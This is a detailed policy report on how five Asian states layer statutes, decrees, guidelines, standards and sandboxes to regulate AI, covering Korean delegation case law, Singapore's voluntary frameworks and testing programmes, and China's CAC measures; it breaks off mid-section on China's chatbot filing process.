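# How Asian states turn AI laws into binding rules: Singapore, China, South Korea, Japan and Vietnam

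## Statutes, decrees, guidelines and sandboxes: the layers of a law

Since 2019, Singapore, China, South Korea, Japan and Vietnam have been writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and have put most of the practical detail in instruments that rank below statutes. South Korea, Japan and Vietnam each have a general AI law. Singapore and China have no comprehensive AI statute. Singapore relies mainly on official guidance and testing, while China relies mainly on binding rules from its ministries and regulators.

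The three AI laws are framework laws, meaning statutes that set aims, principles and general duties and leave most detail to later rules. A statute may require a company to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system, for example, but not specify what the notice must look like or whether a small icon is enough. Those details come in implementing rules, which here means all later instruments, binding or not, that give a statute its working detail. A legislature delegates when it authorises a government or ministry to write rules on a stated matter. The five states differ considerably in how far their legislatures may delegate.

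### From a statute down to a sandbox

Take an invented sentence: "Anyone who supplies an AI system to hospitals shall keep adequate records."

A legislature passes that sentence as part of a statute, and only the legislature can change it. Passing or changing a statute takes time. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which governs how Chinese authorities make law, the Congress's Standing Committee usually discusses a bill at three meetings before it votes. A company that breaks a statutory duty risks a fine, or prison for its managers, only if the legislature has attached that penalty. A duty without a penalty is still law, but officials have little beyond persuasion to enforce it.

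The government can then define "adequate" in a decree, a binding rule that the president, government or cabinet issues under a power in the statute. The decree might oblige suppliers to log every diagnosis and keep the logs for five years. Article 89 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, in the English edition from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), requires the State Council, the president's cabinet, to deliberate on every proposed decree. Parliament does not vote on it, and the government can amend it by the same route. Because the decree only fills in the statute's own word, a supplier that deletes its logs after two years has broken the statute and faces the statute's penalty.

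A ministry rule is narrower still. The health ministry might prescribe the file format of the logs and the portal for submitting them. Such rules are called "measures" in China, "circulars" in Vietnam and "notices" in South Korea. In China, a ministerial meeting adopts the rule and the minister signs it. Breaking the rule can bring a penalty, but the only penalties a Chinese ministry can set on its own authority are warnings, public criticism and fines up to a limit set by the State Council, China's central government.

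*Parliamentary Control of Delegated Legislation* (Chae, 2021) describes a distinction that Korean lawyers adopted from Germany. Presidential decrees and ministerial ordinances bind everyone, while public notifications and directives guide officials internally and in principle do not bind citizens. But the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously upheld a public notification that barred newspapers from giving away free copies and gifts worth more than 20 per cent of their paid circulation. The fair trade statute had left the details of unfair practices to a decree, and the notification filled in what remained. A notification therefore binds when a statute or decree has delegated the matter to it, so a company has to check the statute and decree above a notification to know whether it is binding.

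Committees, usually of engineers and company staff, write technical standards, which set requirements that a laboratory can test. A standard might require logging software to record the time of each entry to the second. The committee revises the standard on its own timetable. Ignoring a standard is not an offence unless a law or a regulator's practice makes it compulsory. Chinese law provides for mandatory national standards and recommended standards. A recommended standard becomes compulsory in effect when the officials who review a product check it against that standard.

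A guideline is official advice. The ministry can publish one without a cabinet meeting and revise it at any time, so guidelines usually contain the worked examples and frequently asked questions. Nobody can be fined just for departing from a guideline, but a supplier that does so must make its own case to the regulator that its records were "adequate".

The last layer is the sandbox, a supervised trial of a product on terms that a regulator agrees with each participant. Some sandboxes offer only help with testing and need no special legal basis. Others temporarily relax a legal duty, which the regulator can do only with higher legal authority. China's legislature may suspend parts of a statute for a fixed period and area, but it must revise the statute if the trial succeeds. In Vietnam, any legal document that creates a pilot must specify its duration and provide for a review. A participant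 that breaks the terms typically loses its place, and the ordinary law applies to it again in full.

Where two layers conflict, the higher one wins. In China the State Council can modify or annul a ministry rule that contradicts a statute.

### Three kinds of gap

Different authors write the layers at different times, and a company can fall between them.

A timing gap is a period in which a statute applies but the rule that explains how to comply with it does not yet exist. For example, a law might require suppliers to put an official label on AI-made pictures from 1 January, when the ministry does not publish the label until June. South Korea once had a gap that lasted thirty years. In the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Omission of Administrative Rule-making About Average Income Case* (2002), sailors had vanished in a storm on their first day at work, so there was no pay record for calculating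 their families' compensation. Labour statutes required the minister to set an average wage for such cases, but no minister had done so, and the families received the minimum. Eight of nine justices held that the omission was unconstitutional, because officials who never write a delegated rule leave a vacuum in the law and so encroach on the legislature's power. The court required both a constitutional duty to write the rule and the passing of "a considerable period of time". Thirty years plainly met the second condition, but the ruling gives much less help to a company that has waited six months.

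A content gap is a matter that the implementing rules leave unclear or settle differently from the statute. One arises, for example, when a law covers AI "used in hiring" and its decree lists software that ranks applicants but doesn't mention software that only books their interviews. The dispute over South Korean prosecutors is a political example. Under the Prosecutors' Office Act, they may directly investigate "important crimes such as corruption and economic crimes" as a presidential decree specifies, and the words "such as" gave officials room to widen the list. The Asia Business Daily's *Park Gyuntaek* reports the lawmaker Park's charge that the Yoon Suk-yeol administration used a decree to classify offences by public officials and election offences as corruption, which restored much of the power the Assembly had taken away.

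A force gap arises when a statute imposes a duty but the details exist only in non-binding guidance. For example, a law may require developers to test their systems "sufficiently" when only a ministry handbook explains what counts as sufficient. Cautious companies follow the handbook anyway, but a less cautious competitor may lawfully do something cheaper.

### How far a legislature may delegate

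South Korea has the most developed doctrine on delegation. Under Article 37 of its constitution, only an Act of the National Assembly may restrict citizens' rights. Under Article 75, the president may issue decrees needed to enforce Acts, and decrees on matters that an Act delegates "with the scope specifically defined". The Supreme Court of Korea (2000) took this to mean that a statute must fix in advance the purpose, content and scope of what it delegates, a principle lawyers call the rule against blanket delegation.

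The courts ask whether the people bound by a statute could roughly predict what the decree will contain. This test can be fairly loose, as the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Presidential Decree That Determines Provisions of the Labor Standards Act* (2019) shows. The case concerned a worker dismissed after a week by a business with four or fewer staff. The statute applied in full to businesses with five or more employees, but for smaller ones it provided only that "some provisions" might apply, as a decree would prescribe. The majority found a sufficient standard in the history of the statute, which had gradually extended protection to more workplaces while sparing small employers some of the burden. Two justices dissented because they found no standard in the text that could guide an official in choosing which provisions to include in the decree.

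South Korea's AI law contains a delegation of this type. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the definition of high-impact AI lists ten fields of use and lets a presidential decree add others that significantly affect life, physical safety and basic rights. The ten named fields count in the delegation's favour under the 2019 test, because a reader can guess from them what sort of field might be added.

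Vietnam's lawmakers are more concerned with when the detail of a law arrives than with how specific the delegation is. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Promulgation of Legal Documents No. 64/2025/QH15* (2025) ranks the layers from the constitution through statutes, government decrees and prime ministerial decisions to ministers' circulars. Article 53 requires a decree or circular that details a statute to take effect at the same time as the provisions it details, but sets out no consequence if it doesn't. Central documents ordinarily take effect no sooner than 45 days after signature, so officials should in principle finish a decree at least 45 days before the statute takes effect. A fast-track procedure allows documents to take effect on the day they are signed and cuts written consultation to three days.

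The same law restricts the use of official guidance, which other governments use freely to fill gaps in statutes. Vietnamese officials may issue guidance on decrees and circulars, but it may not change their provisions or add new ones. They may not issue such guidance on statutes, because interpreting statutes is the role of the Assembly's Standing Committee. A ministry that wants to fill a gap in a statute therefore has to issue a formal legal document.

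Chinese law reserves certain matters to statute, including crimes and their punishments, the deprivation of personal freedom, taxation and the basic civil and economic systems. On some of these, the legislature may authorise the State Council to regulate first, ordinarily for no more than five years. Article 91 of the Legislation Law confines ministry rules to implementing statutes or the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders. Without a basis in one of those, a ministry may not reduce anyone's rights, increase anyone's obligations or enlarge its own powers. How strictly this limits ministries depends on how broadly the higher text is read, and since a State Council decision or order is enough, a ministry does not always need a statute. Ministries are supervised mainly by other officials, who review their rules. A ministry must file each rule within 30 days, according to NPC Observer's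 *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking*.

Under Japan's constitution, the Diet (parliament) is the sole law-making organ, and a cabinet order may contain criminal penalties only where a statute authorises them. The Cabinet Act also bars cabinet orders from imposing duties or restricting rights without delegation from a statute. Where they lack such authority, ministries have long relied on administrative guidance, meaning requests, recommendations and advice to particular companies. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 defines this guidance as distinct from a legal order. It depends on the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat a company badly for declining. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), the government's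 own English version, contains only one delegation to cabinet order, which concerns the running of an AI headquarters inside the cabinet. The Act lets the government publish guidelines and give advice but gives it no power to make either binding.

Singapore's constitution has no counterpart to the Korean demand for specificity. Singapore law distinguishes subsidiary legislation from texts without legislative effect, such as guidelines. Subsidiary legislation consists of rules, regulations and orders that a minister or agency makes under an Act and that have legislative effect. The maker must publish them in the official Gazette, they may not contradict an Act, and a court can strike them down if they exceed the power that Parliament gave. The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 provides for both kinds of text. One section lets the data protection commission make regulations, and another lets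 it issue advisory guidelines on how it will interpret the Act. The commission states in those guidelines that they bind neither itself nor anyone else.

### Basic acts

Japan and South Korea both use "basic acts", ordinary statutes that set the direction for a field of policy and leave the details to other statutes, plans and decrees. Unlike Germany's Basic Law, they are not constitutions. The Japanese term is *kihonhō* and the Korean term is *gibonbeop*, the same Chinese characters pronounced differently. Official Korean translators prefer "framework act", which is why the South Korean AI law appears under two titles in English. Japan's Basic Act on Education dates from 1947, and South Korea's framework act on small and medium-sized enterprises dates from 1966.

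A basic act typically opens with a statement of purpose and a set of principles. It then sets out the responsibilities of the state, local governments, businesses and citizens, and orders the government to draw up a basic plan. It often also creates a headquarters under the prime minister. Japan's AI law has all of these parts, though its title lacks the word "basic". Its drafters explicitly tied it to two older basic acts, one on science and technology and one on the digital society. South Korea's AI law does have "basic" in its title, and it also places duties backed by fines on companies, which basic acts often don't do.

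In a climate case in August 2024, the Constitutional Court of Korea limited how much a basic act may leave to the government. The Carbon Neutrality Framework Act required a cut in greenhouse gas emissions of at least 35 per cent from 2018 levels by 2030, and a decree set the figure at 40 per cent. For 2031 to 2049 the Act gave no figure and only required the government to set new targets every five years. International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)* reports that the Court found this breached the principle that the legislature itself must settle the essential choices, here the long-term path of climate policy. Eco-Business' *South Korean court is Asia's first to rule that government climate action* notes that the judges left the provision in force until a deadline for amending it. The reasoning relies heavily on the burden that delay shifts to future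 generations, so it does not carry over to AI directly. Still, the Assembly cannot assume that it may leave essential choices to the government because a law is called a "framework".

### The case for and against delegation

The usual argument for delegation is speed. Chae calls growing delegation necessary and inevitable, given the complexity of modern government and the limits on parliamentary time. Amending China's Cybersecurity Law, for example, took more than three years. According to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the first public consultation opened in September 2022, and the amendment passed on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The Vietnamese government also learned the value of speed from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2025 it regained the power to issue resolutions as legal documents. According to the law firm Viet An Law,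 the justice ministry said the government needed an instrument that could take effect at once.

An older argument rests on expertise. James Landis, an American regulator and law professor, argued in *The Administrative Process* (1938) that modern industry needs continuous supervision by specialists, which a legislature that moves from subject to subject cannot supply. AI fits his description well. A parliament can decide that the most powerful models deserve extra scrutiny, but the computing-power threshold for identifying them may need revising within a year or two, and few legislators could say what it should be.

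The competing concern is predictability. Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) lists several ways of failing to make law, including not publishing the rules, making them impossible to understand, and changing them too often for people to follow. When a duty takes effect before the decree that explains it, the result is close to an unpublished rule. Decrees are attractive because they are easy to amend, but this also makes it easier to change them too often. A detailed decree can still be far more predictable than a vague statute if it is issued before the duty takes effect and then stays unchanged for a while. The dispute is therefore partly about whether decrees are issued on time. As the thirty-year wait of the Korean sailors' families shows, the power to write a rule quickly does not ensure that it gets written.

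The more basic objection to delegation is democratic. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that the people had entrusted law-making to the legislature, which had no right to pass it on. Few lawyers now accept this without qualification. Chae criticises the extreme form, "skeleton" legislation, which sets out a general structure without the substance and which critics call a blank cheque to unelected officials. In South Korea, the number of laws increased about 1.8-fold between 1985 and 2015, while delegations to decrees and ordinances increased 5.4-fold, from 7,777 to 41,902.

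Parliamentary checks have not kept up. In 2015 the National Assembly voted to let its committees request changes to decrees, but President Park Geun-hye vetoed the bill as a breach of the separation of powers. Since 2020 the full Assembly has been able to send the government its objections to a decree, though the government may refuse if it gives reasons. The Assembly's legal staff found problems in 141 of the 2,582 instruments that committees sent them between 2008 and 2012, and in 139 of 3,391 over the next four years, or roughly one in twenty. That low rate is some reassurance about legality, but it doesn't answer the democratic objection, because a decree can comply with its parent statute and still settle a question that the Assembly never debated.

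The five states have combined these layers for AI as follows.

| State | Top statute | Main implementing rules | Do they bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | None for AI; general statutes such as the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 | Advisory guidelines, voluntary testing | No, though the general statutes do |
| China | No comprehensive AI statute; Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026 | Ministry "measures", technical standards | Measures do; standards when mandatory or when regulators check against them |
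| South Korea | AI framework act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Enforcement decree, notices, guidelines | The decree does; notices when a statute or decree delegates to them; guidelines do not |
| Japan | AI promotion act, June 2025 | Basic plan, guidelines | Not on companies |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence, December 2025 | Decrees, prime ministerial decisions, circulars | Yes |

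## Singapore since 2019: guidance and testing without an AI statute

Singapore has no framework AI law whose details officials could set by decree. Instead, they describe good practice in guidelines and testing tools, while penalties come from older or narrower statutes on subjects such as personal data and medical devices.

Most of the guidance comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the technology industry. The Personal Data Protection Commission, which enforces the data protection statute, is part of IMDA. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, supervises banks and insurers and issues its own guidance to them.

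### Three model frameworks

The commission published the first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. Both editions deal with what Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* calls "traditional AI", chiefly software that scores, ranks or predicts. The commission asked companies to be able to explain the decisions they make with such software, and to decide how much human involvement each decision needs based on how likely and how severe any harm would be. An online shop can leave its product recommendations to software because a bad one does little harm, but a doctor who uses software to suggest diagnoses should still make the final decision.

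Generative AI made this approach harder to apply, because one company may train a model, another may host it and a third may build the product that customers see. IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, from May 2024, covers nine topics, including training data, incident reporting and the labelling of AI-made content. IMDA proposed assigning responsibility according to how much control each company has, as in cloud computing, where the provider secures the data centre and the customer protects its own passwords. It also wanted developers to disclose basic facts about their models in a standard form, similar to a food label. Much of the framework describes work that governments and researchers had yet to do, so a company can't use it as a checklist as it can the 2020 edition.

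The third framework covers AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions with tools. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law.

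### Bounding the risk of an agent

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts and begins with decisions a company should make before it builds or buys anything. It distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it may do, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide when and how to act. Action-space depends mostly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only read a company database has a smaller action-space than one that can also change the records, and an agent that operates a computer and browser can do nearly anything a person at that computer could. A company can limit autonomy by writing out each step of a procedure or by requiring a person to approve the steps.

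The risk of a use depends on both properties and on whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. IMDA lists five kinds of harm: wrong actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Errors can also spread between agents. If one agent invents an inventory figure, the agents that rely on it may order far too much or too little. IMDA therefore advises companies to restrict an agent's tools at the planning stage, and to give each agent an identity and access rights so that staff can trace what it did.

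Dayos, a business automation company with headquarters in Singapore, contributed a case study to the May update. It built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* explains how Dayos assessed every type of request for the severity of a mistake, how easily staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically supervise it. The company then assigned each type to a tier:

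| Tier | Type of request | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low severity, fully reversible, such as password resets | Acts alone; the company audits its actions biweekly |
| 2 | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but acts only after a person approves |
| 3 | High severity, hard to reverse, such as changes to access permissions | May not act |

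The case shows how a company can turn a general recommendation into settings that an engineer can apply, and how much IMDA leaves to the company's judgement. Dayos puts password resets in its lowest tier, and no official has to approve that choice. Criminals have broken into large companies by persuading help desks to reset a password, and an audit every fortnight or so could come too late to stop them, though Dayos may well have other defences.

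### Accountability, controls and users

The second part of the framework, on human accountability, asks companies to define the responsibilities of their own staff and outside suppliers. The May version separates the duties of agent platform providers from those of developers who build applications on the platforms. IMDA also asks companies to set checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, particularly one that is costly or irreversible.

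Human approval is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed well in the past. A reviewer who has approved 200 sensible requests may not read the next one carefully. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch large numbers of agents, so it advises companies to audit the reviewers as well. According to Baker McKenzie, the May version suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. If reviewers almost never override the agent and reply within seconds, their approvals may be a formality, although a very reliable agent would also produce few overrides.

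Tencent, the Chinese technology company, addressed the same problem in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, the agent needs permission to edit files, run commands or use the network. It explains complicated commands in plain English and asks for fresh approval of suspicious ones, even if the user approved them in advance.

The third part covers technical controls at each stage of the agent's life. During development, the company should give the agent only the access it needs and add safeguards for its planning, tools and communication protocols. Before release, testers should check whether the agent completes whole tasks accurately, follows company policy and uses its tools correctly. They should test agents both individually and in groups. After release, the company should expand access gradually and keep monitoring. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services,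 first limited its AI coding assistants to its own employees and low-risk systems, and barred external tools while it set up central logging.

IMDA's May version also distinguishes controls in the structure of a system from controls in a prompt. Removing an agent's right to delete records blocks that route to deletion, while a prompt telling the agent not to delete them works only if the model interprets and follows it correctly. Structural controls are therefore more dependable where the harm would be serious, but requirements such as being tactful with a grieving customer are hard to express as access rights.

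The fourth part, on the people who use agents, says companies should tell them what an agent can do, which data it can reach and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Workday, a supplier of personnel and finance software, tells users at the outset that they are dealing with an AI tool and shows them its reasoning. IMDA also recommends training, because employees who hand over their work may lose the skill to check it. The May version warns that if agents do all the entry-level tasks, a company may have nobody who can run the process by hand when the agents fail.

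### AI Verify and the assurance sandbox

IMDA and the commission launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022. Companies can use it to check their own systems against internationally recognised principles. In 2023, IMDA released the code publicly and set up the non-profit AI Verify Foundation to develop it with industry.

A company downloads the toolkit and runs it on its own computers, so it does not have to hand its model or its customers' data to an official. It loads the model and a set of test data, then selects the technical tests. The fairness test compares results between groups, such as the rates at which a loan model wrongly rejects men and women. The robustness test alters the inputs, perhaps by blurring an image, and measures how far performance drops. The explainability test estimates which inputs most influenced the results. The company then answers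 questions about its procedures, such as whether anyone has assessed the risks, and points to supporting documents. The toolkit combines the test results and answers in a report that the company may show to customers or keep to itself.

The report is not a certificate, and IMDA sets no pass mark. A company that chooses unrepresentative test data will get a misleadingly good result. The original technical tests suited models that classify or predict, but not chatbots, whose answers have no single correct form. In 2024 the foundation released Project Moonshot, which partly addressed this limitation with benchmark questions for language models and tools for deliberately attacking them. IMDA followed it with a starter kit for testing applications that use language models. In January 2026 the ministry said that IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agents.

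In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation moved from tools to supervised trials with the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair worked on a real application, since a model that does well on general benchmarks may still fail in a particular hospital or bank. The pair first agreed which failures mattered. For a tool that summarises patients' records, for example, omitting an allergy matters far more than clumsy wording. The testers then assembled test cases, ran them and judged the results, and both sides reported what they had learned.

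The foundation's May 2025 report on the pilot found that participants rarely had suitable test data and had to create it. It also found that checking only the final output was often inadequate, because an application may retrieve the wrong document several steps earlier. Many testers used one language model to grade another, which is cheap and fast, but they needed people to calibrate the grader.

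The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025, and IMDA extended it to AI agents. Participants bring an application and get help finding a tester and designing the tests, which can give them evidence about their product. They remain subject to all existing laws, so a hospital in the sandbox has the same duties over patient data as one outside it. Completing the programme does not protect a participant from regulators or lawsuits. By contrast, MAS has run a sandbox since 2016 in which it can relax some of its own requirements for a financial trial, such as minimum capital, while keeping others, such as the confidentiality of customer information.

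### Where binding force comes from

The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 has the widest reach of the binding statutes. A company that trains or runs AI on personal data must protect the data and needs consent to use it, unless one of the Act's exceptions applies, such as the one for improving its business. The Personal Data Protection Commission can order a company to stop using data or destroy it, and can impose a fine of up to S$1 million or, for larger companies, 10 per cent of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. In March 2024 the commission issued advisory guidelines on how it interprets the Act when companies use personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. A company that disregards them risks breaching the Act, because the duties they explain are binding.

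The Act barely covers systems that harm people without misusing their data, but Parliament has dealt with some of those harms separately. In October 2024 it banned realistic, digitally manipulated election advertising that shows candidates saying or doing things they never said or did. The ban runs from the writ of election until polling closes, and covers older editing techniques as well as AI. A candidate can ask the returning officer, who runs the election, to act on a video. A social media company that ignores an order to remove it faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Other offenders face a fine of up to S$1,000, up to twelve months in prison, or both. The ban first applied in the general election of May 2025.

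The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which Parliament passed in November 2025, applies outside elections. It creates a commission that victims of online harm can turn to and that can order people and platforms to take material down. The Act lists 13 harms, including "inauthentic material abuse", which covers deepfakes. The government planned to start with five others, among them harassment and intimate image abuse, and to add the rest in stages, so the deepfake provisions would take effect later.

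Singapore regulates medical AI under the Health Products Act 2007. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is a medical device, and all but the lowest-risk class must be registered with the Health Sciences Authority before sale. The authority's guidelines describe the evidence it expects for AI, including details of the training data and how the developer will control a model that keeps learning. A developer that departs from the guidelines still has to persuade the authority to register its product. This is the clearest example among Singapore's rules of guidance that has practical force because the law requires approval.

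In finance, MAS issues binding notices as well as guidelines. One notice requires banks to limit unplanned downtime of each critical system to four hours in any twelve months. If a bank's AI agent crashes its payment system for a day, the bank has breached that notice, regardless of how it managed the agent.

### The Monetary Authority's AI guidelines

MAS issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, after consulting from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and to every form of AI, including generative AI and agents.

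Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four key expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk. The board and senior management are responsible for oversight, which includes deciding how much AI risk the institution will accept (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). The expectation on third parties may prove the most demanding. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver even where someone else developed or operates it. A bank that rents a chatbot will therefore want testing results and contractual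 promises from the supplier, so the guidelines also affect companies that MAS does not supervise.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts of the MAS guidelines on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capability from 7 October 2028. By then, almost three years will have passed since the consultation opened. IMDA revised its agent framework in four months, but a bank faces no direct consequence for ignoring IMDA, whereas MAS examiners will ask banks about the MAS guidelines.

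Those questions matter because MAS may consider a departure from its guidelines when it assesses an institution's risk. A poor assessment can mean closer supervision, which banks dislike enough to take the guidelines seriously. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* described the draft as generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, but still expected major compliance work. MLex (2025) reported that the draft called for a firm-wide inventory of AI, which is a large job for a bank with hundreds of models.

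In March 2026, MAS released a practical toolkit for institutions, with a handbook and case studies. A consortium of 24 members, including banks and insurers, developed it. Guidance on AI agents is still incomplete, and MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what more it needs. Meanwhile, Tan (2026) reports in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* that MAS is to develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would let institutions establish an agent's identity, whom it acts for and what it may do. Many institutions have not yet set terms on which agents may use their services.

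### Whether voluntary guidance works

There is good evidence that companies take part. Besides the 60 companies that commented on the agent framework and the 33 organisations in the assurance pilot, the AI Verify Foundation started in 2023 with more than 60 members, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. More than ten organisations supplied case studies for the May update. Singapore's officials clearly have the attention of large technology companies, and the companies' experience has improved the guidance.

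There is far less evidence that companies comply. IMDA doesn't require anyone to report whether they follow a framework, so nobody can calculate what share of companies do. Its *Singapore Digital Economy Report* (2025) found that the proportion of small and medium-sized companies using AI rose from 4.2 per cent in 2023 to 14.5 per cent in 2024, and that of larger companies from 44 to 62.5 per cent, but these figures don't measure how carefully companies use it. The few dozen organisations in IMDA's programmes are a small, self-selected share of those using AI.

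The case studies have the same weakness. Companies volunteer them, describe their own controls and have no reason to submit a failure. Workday's account shows that it tells users about its recruitment agent, but this doesn't show that the agent treats candidates fairly. Some of the enthusiasm also comes from contributors. Rajah & Tann, which strongly encourages clients to engage early with the agent framework, says that its head of technology wrote part of the May additions. The advice may still be good, but the claim that voluntary guidance changes behaviour rests mainly on examples from companies that were already willing to follow it.

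### The argument over a statute

The government has argued for patience. In 2023 Lee Wan Sie, then IMDA's director for trusted AI, told CNBC that Singapore was not looking at regulating AI at that point and wanted to learn how people were using it. In January 2026 the ministry described a "practical and balanced approach", with guardrails that leave room for innovation. Singapore's small market is a further reason for caution, since a foreign developer that finds the rules too costly can leave the country out of a launch.

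The government does legislate when it can identify a specific harm. The election ban became law less than seven months before the next general election, and the online safety law gave victims a new place to complain. This approach avoids having to define AI, and Parliament debates each restriction in detail, which partly answers the democratic objection to skeleton laws. The drawback is that Parliament can act only after somebody notices a harm.

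Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argued in *We, the Robots?* (2021) that existing laws can handle much of what AI does but that some of it needs new rules and institutions. The gaps in Singapore's rules are clearest outside the regulated sectors. If a letting agency's software wrongly turns away a tenant, the agency has broken no AI rule, and the tenant must try to bring the complaint under data protection, contract or negligence law. IMDA cannot fine a company just for releasing an untested AI agent.

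In a 2021 report, the Singapore Academy of Law's Law Reform Committee examined criminal liability for harm caused by autonomous systems. Criminal law usually depends on what a person intended, knew or carelessly overlooked, but an autonomous system may injure somebody when no individual meets any of those tests. The committee discussed, as one option, requiring particular organisations to take reasonable measures against harm, as employers already must under workplace safety law. Such a duty would suit Singapore's existing method because Parliament would only have to enact the general obligation. Courts could look to IMDA's frameworks to decide what was reasonable, so the technical detail could stay in documents that IMDA can revise within months.

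## China since 2021: binding rules before any AI statute

China, like Singapore, has no comprehensive AI statute, but its regulators have issued binding measures on particular uses of AI since December 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, leads this work and usually issues the measures jointly with other ministries. The legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, when four sets of measures were already in force.

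### Four sets of measures

The measures on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to software that selects videos, ranks search results, assigns orders to delivery riders or generates content. A platform must let users switch off recommendations based on their personal profile, and may not use their habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file each algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch. For recommendation algorithms, filing resembles registration, since the company describes the algorithm, attaches its own assessment and receives a number. A provider that refuses to correct a breach faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about US$14,000). The maximum is the most that a ministry can ordinarily set on its own authority.

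The measures on deep synthesis, the Chinese term for software that generates or alters text, images, voices and video, took effect on 10 January 2023. They mainly targeted deepfakes. Providers must verify users' identities, conspicuously label content that could mislead the public, and remind users to get separate consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. The CAC and its co-issuers signed the measures on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published them on 11 December, so they were partly out of date before they took effect.

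Regulators had drafted measures on generative AI by April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. The draft required AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final text instead requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. It also exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and drops a proposed fine of up to 100,000 yuan. Regulators now apply the penalties in the statutes that the measures cite. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

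The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms check the metadata of what users upload. If it identifies the file as AI-made, the platform labels the post as AI-made. If only the user declares it, the platform labels the post as possibly AI-made, and if the platform only detects traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected to be AI-made. A mandatory national standard took effect on the same day and set details such as the size of the lettering, which must be at least 5 per cent of an image's shortest side.

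| Measures | In force | Existing laws and rules they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law, State Council rules on internet information services |
| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | The same four |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law, Science and Technology Progress Law |
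| Labelling | 1 September 2025 | Cybersecurity Law and the three sets of measures above |

None of these statutes was about AI. The labelling measures rest largely on earlier measures and cannot draw more authority from them than those earlier measures have. The CAC also issued the labelling measures under a notice, which ranks below a ministry rule, and they set no fines of their own.

This layering lets regulators reuse their tools. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how the early rules share a registry of algorithms and a security self-assessment. With each new measure, regulators could send companies to an existing procedure.

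### A chatbot's route to launch

Under China's generative AI measures, a company that offers a chatbot to the public needs a security assessment and a filing if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Rules that the CAC and the police issued in 2018 apply that phrase to forums, chat groups, live streams and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can move people to act together. Regulators treat general-purpose chatbots as covered. The measures do not apply to a chatbot used only by the company's own staff.

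The company does the assessment itself or hires a testing firm, then gives the provincial office of the CAC a report, along with its test questions, blocked keywords, rules for annotating data and terms of service. Provincial officials review the documents and try out the model, and the national CAC makes the final decision. Approved services go on a public list. The company must also file its algorithm under the 2022 procedure. A developer that only connects its product to a model already on the list can register with the provincial office instead, which is quicker.

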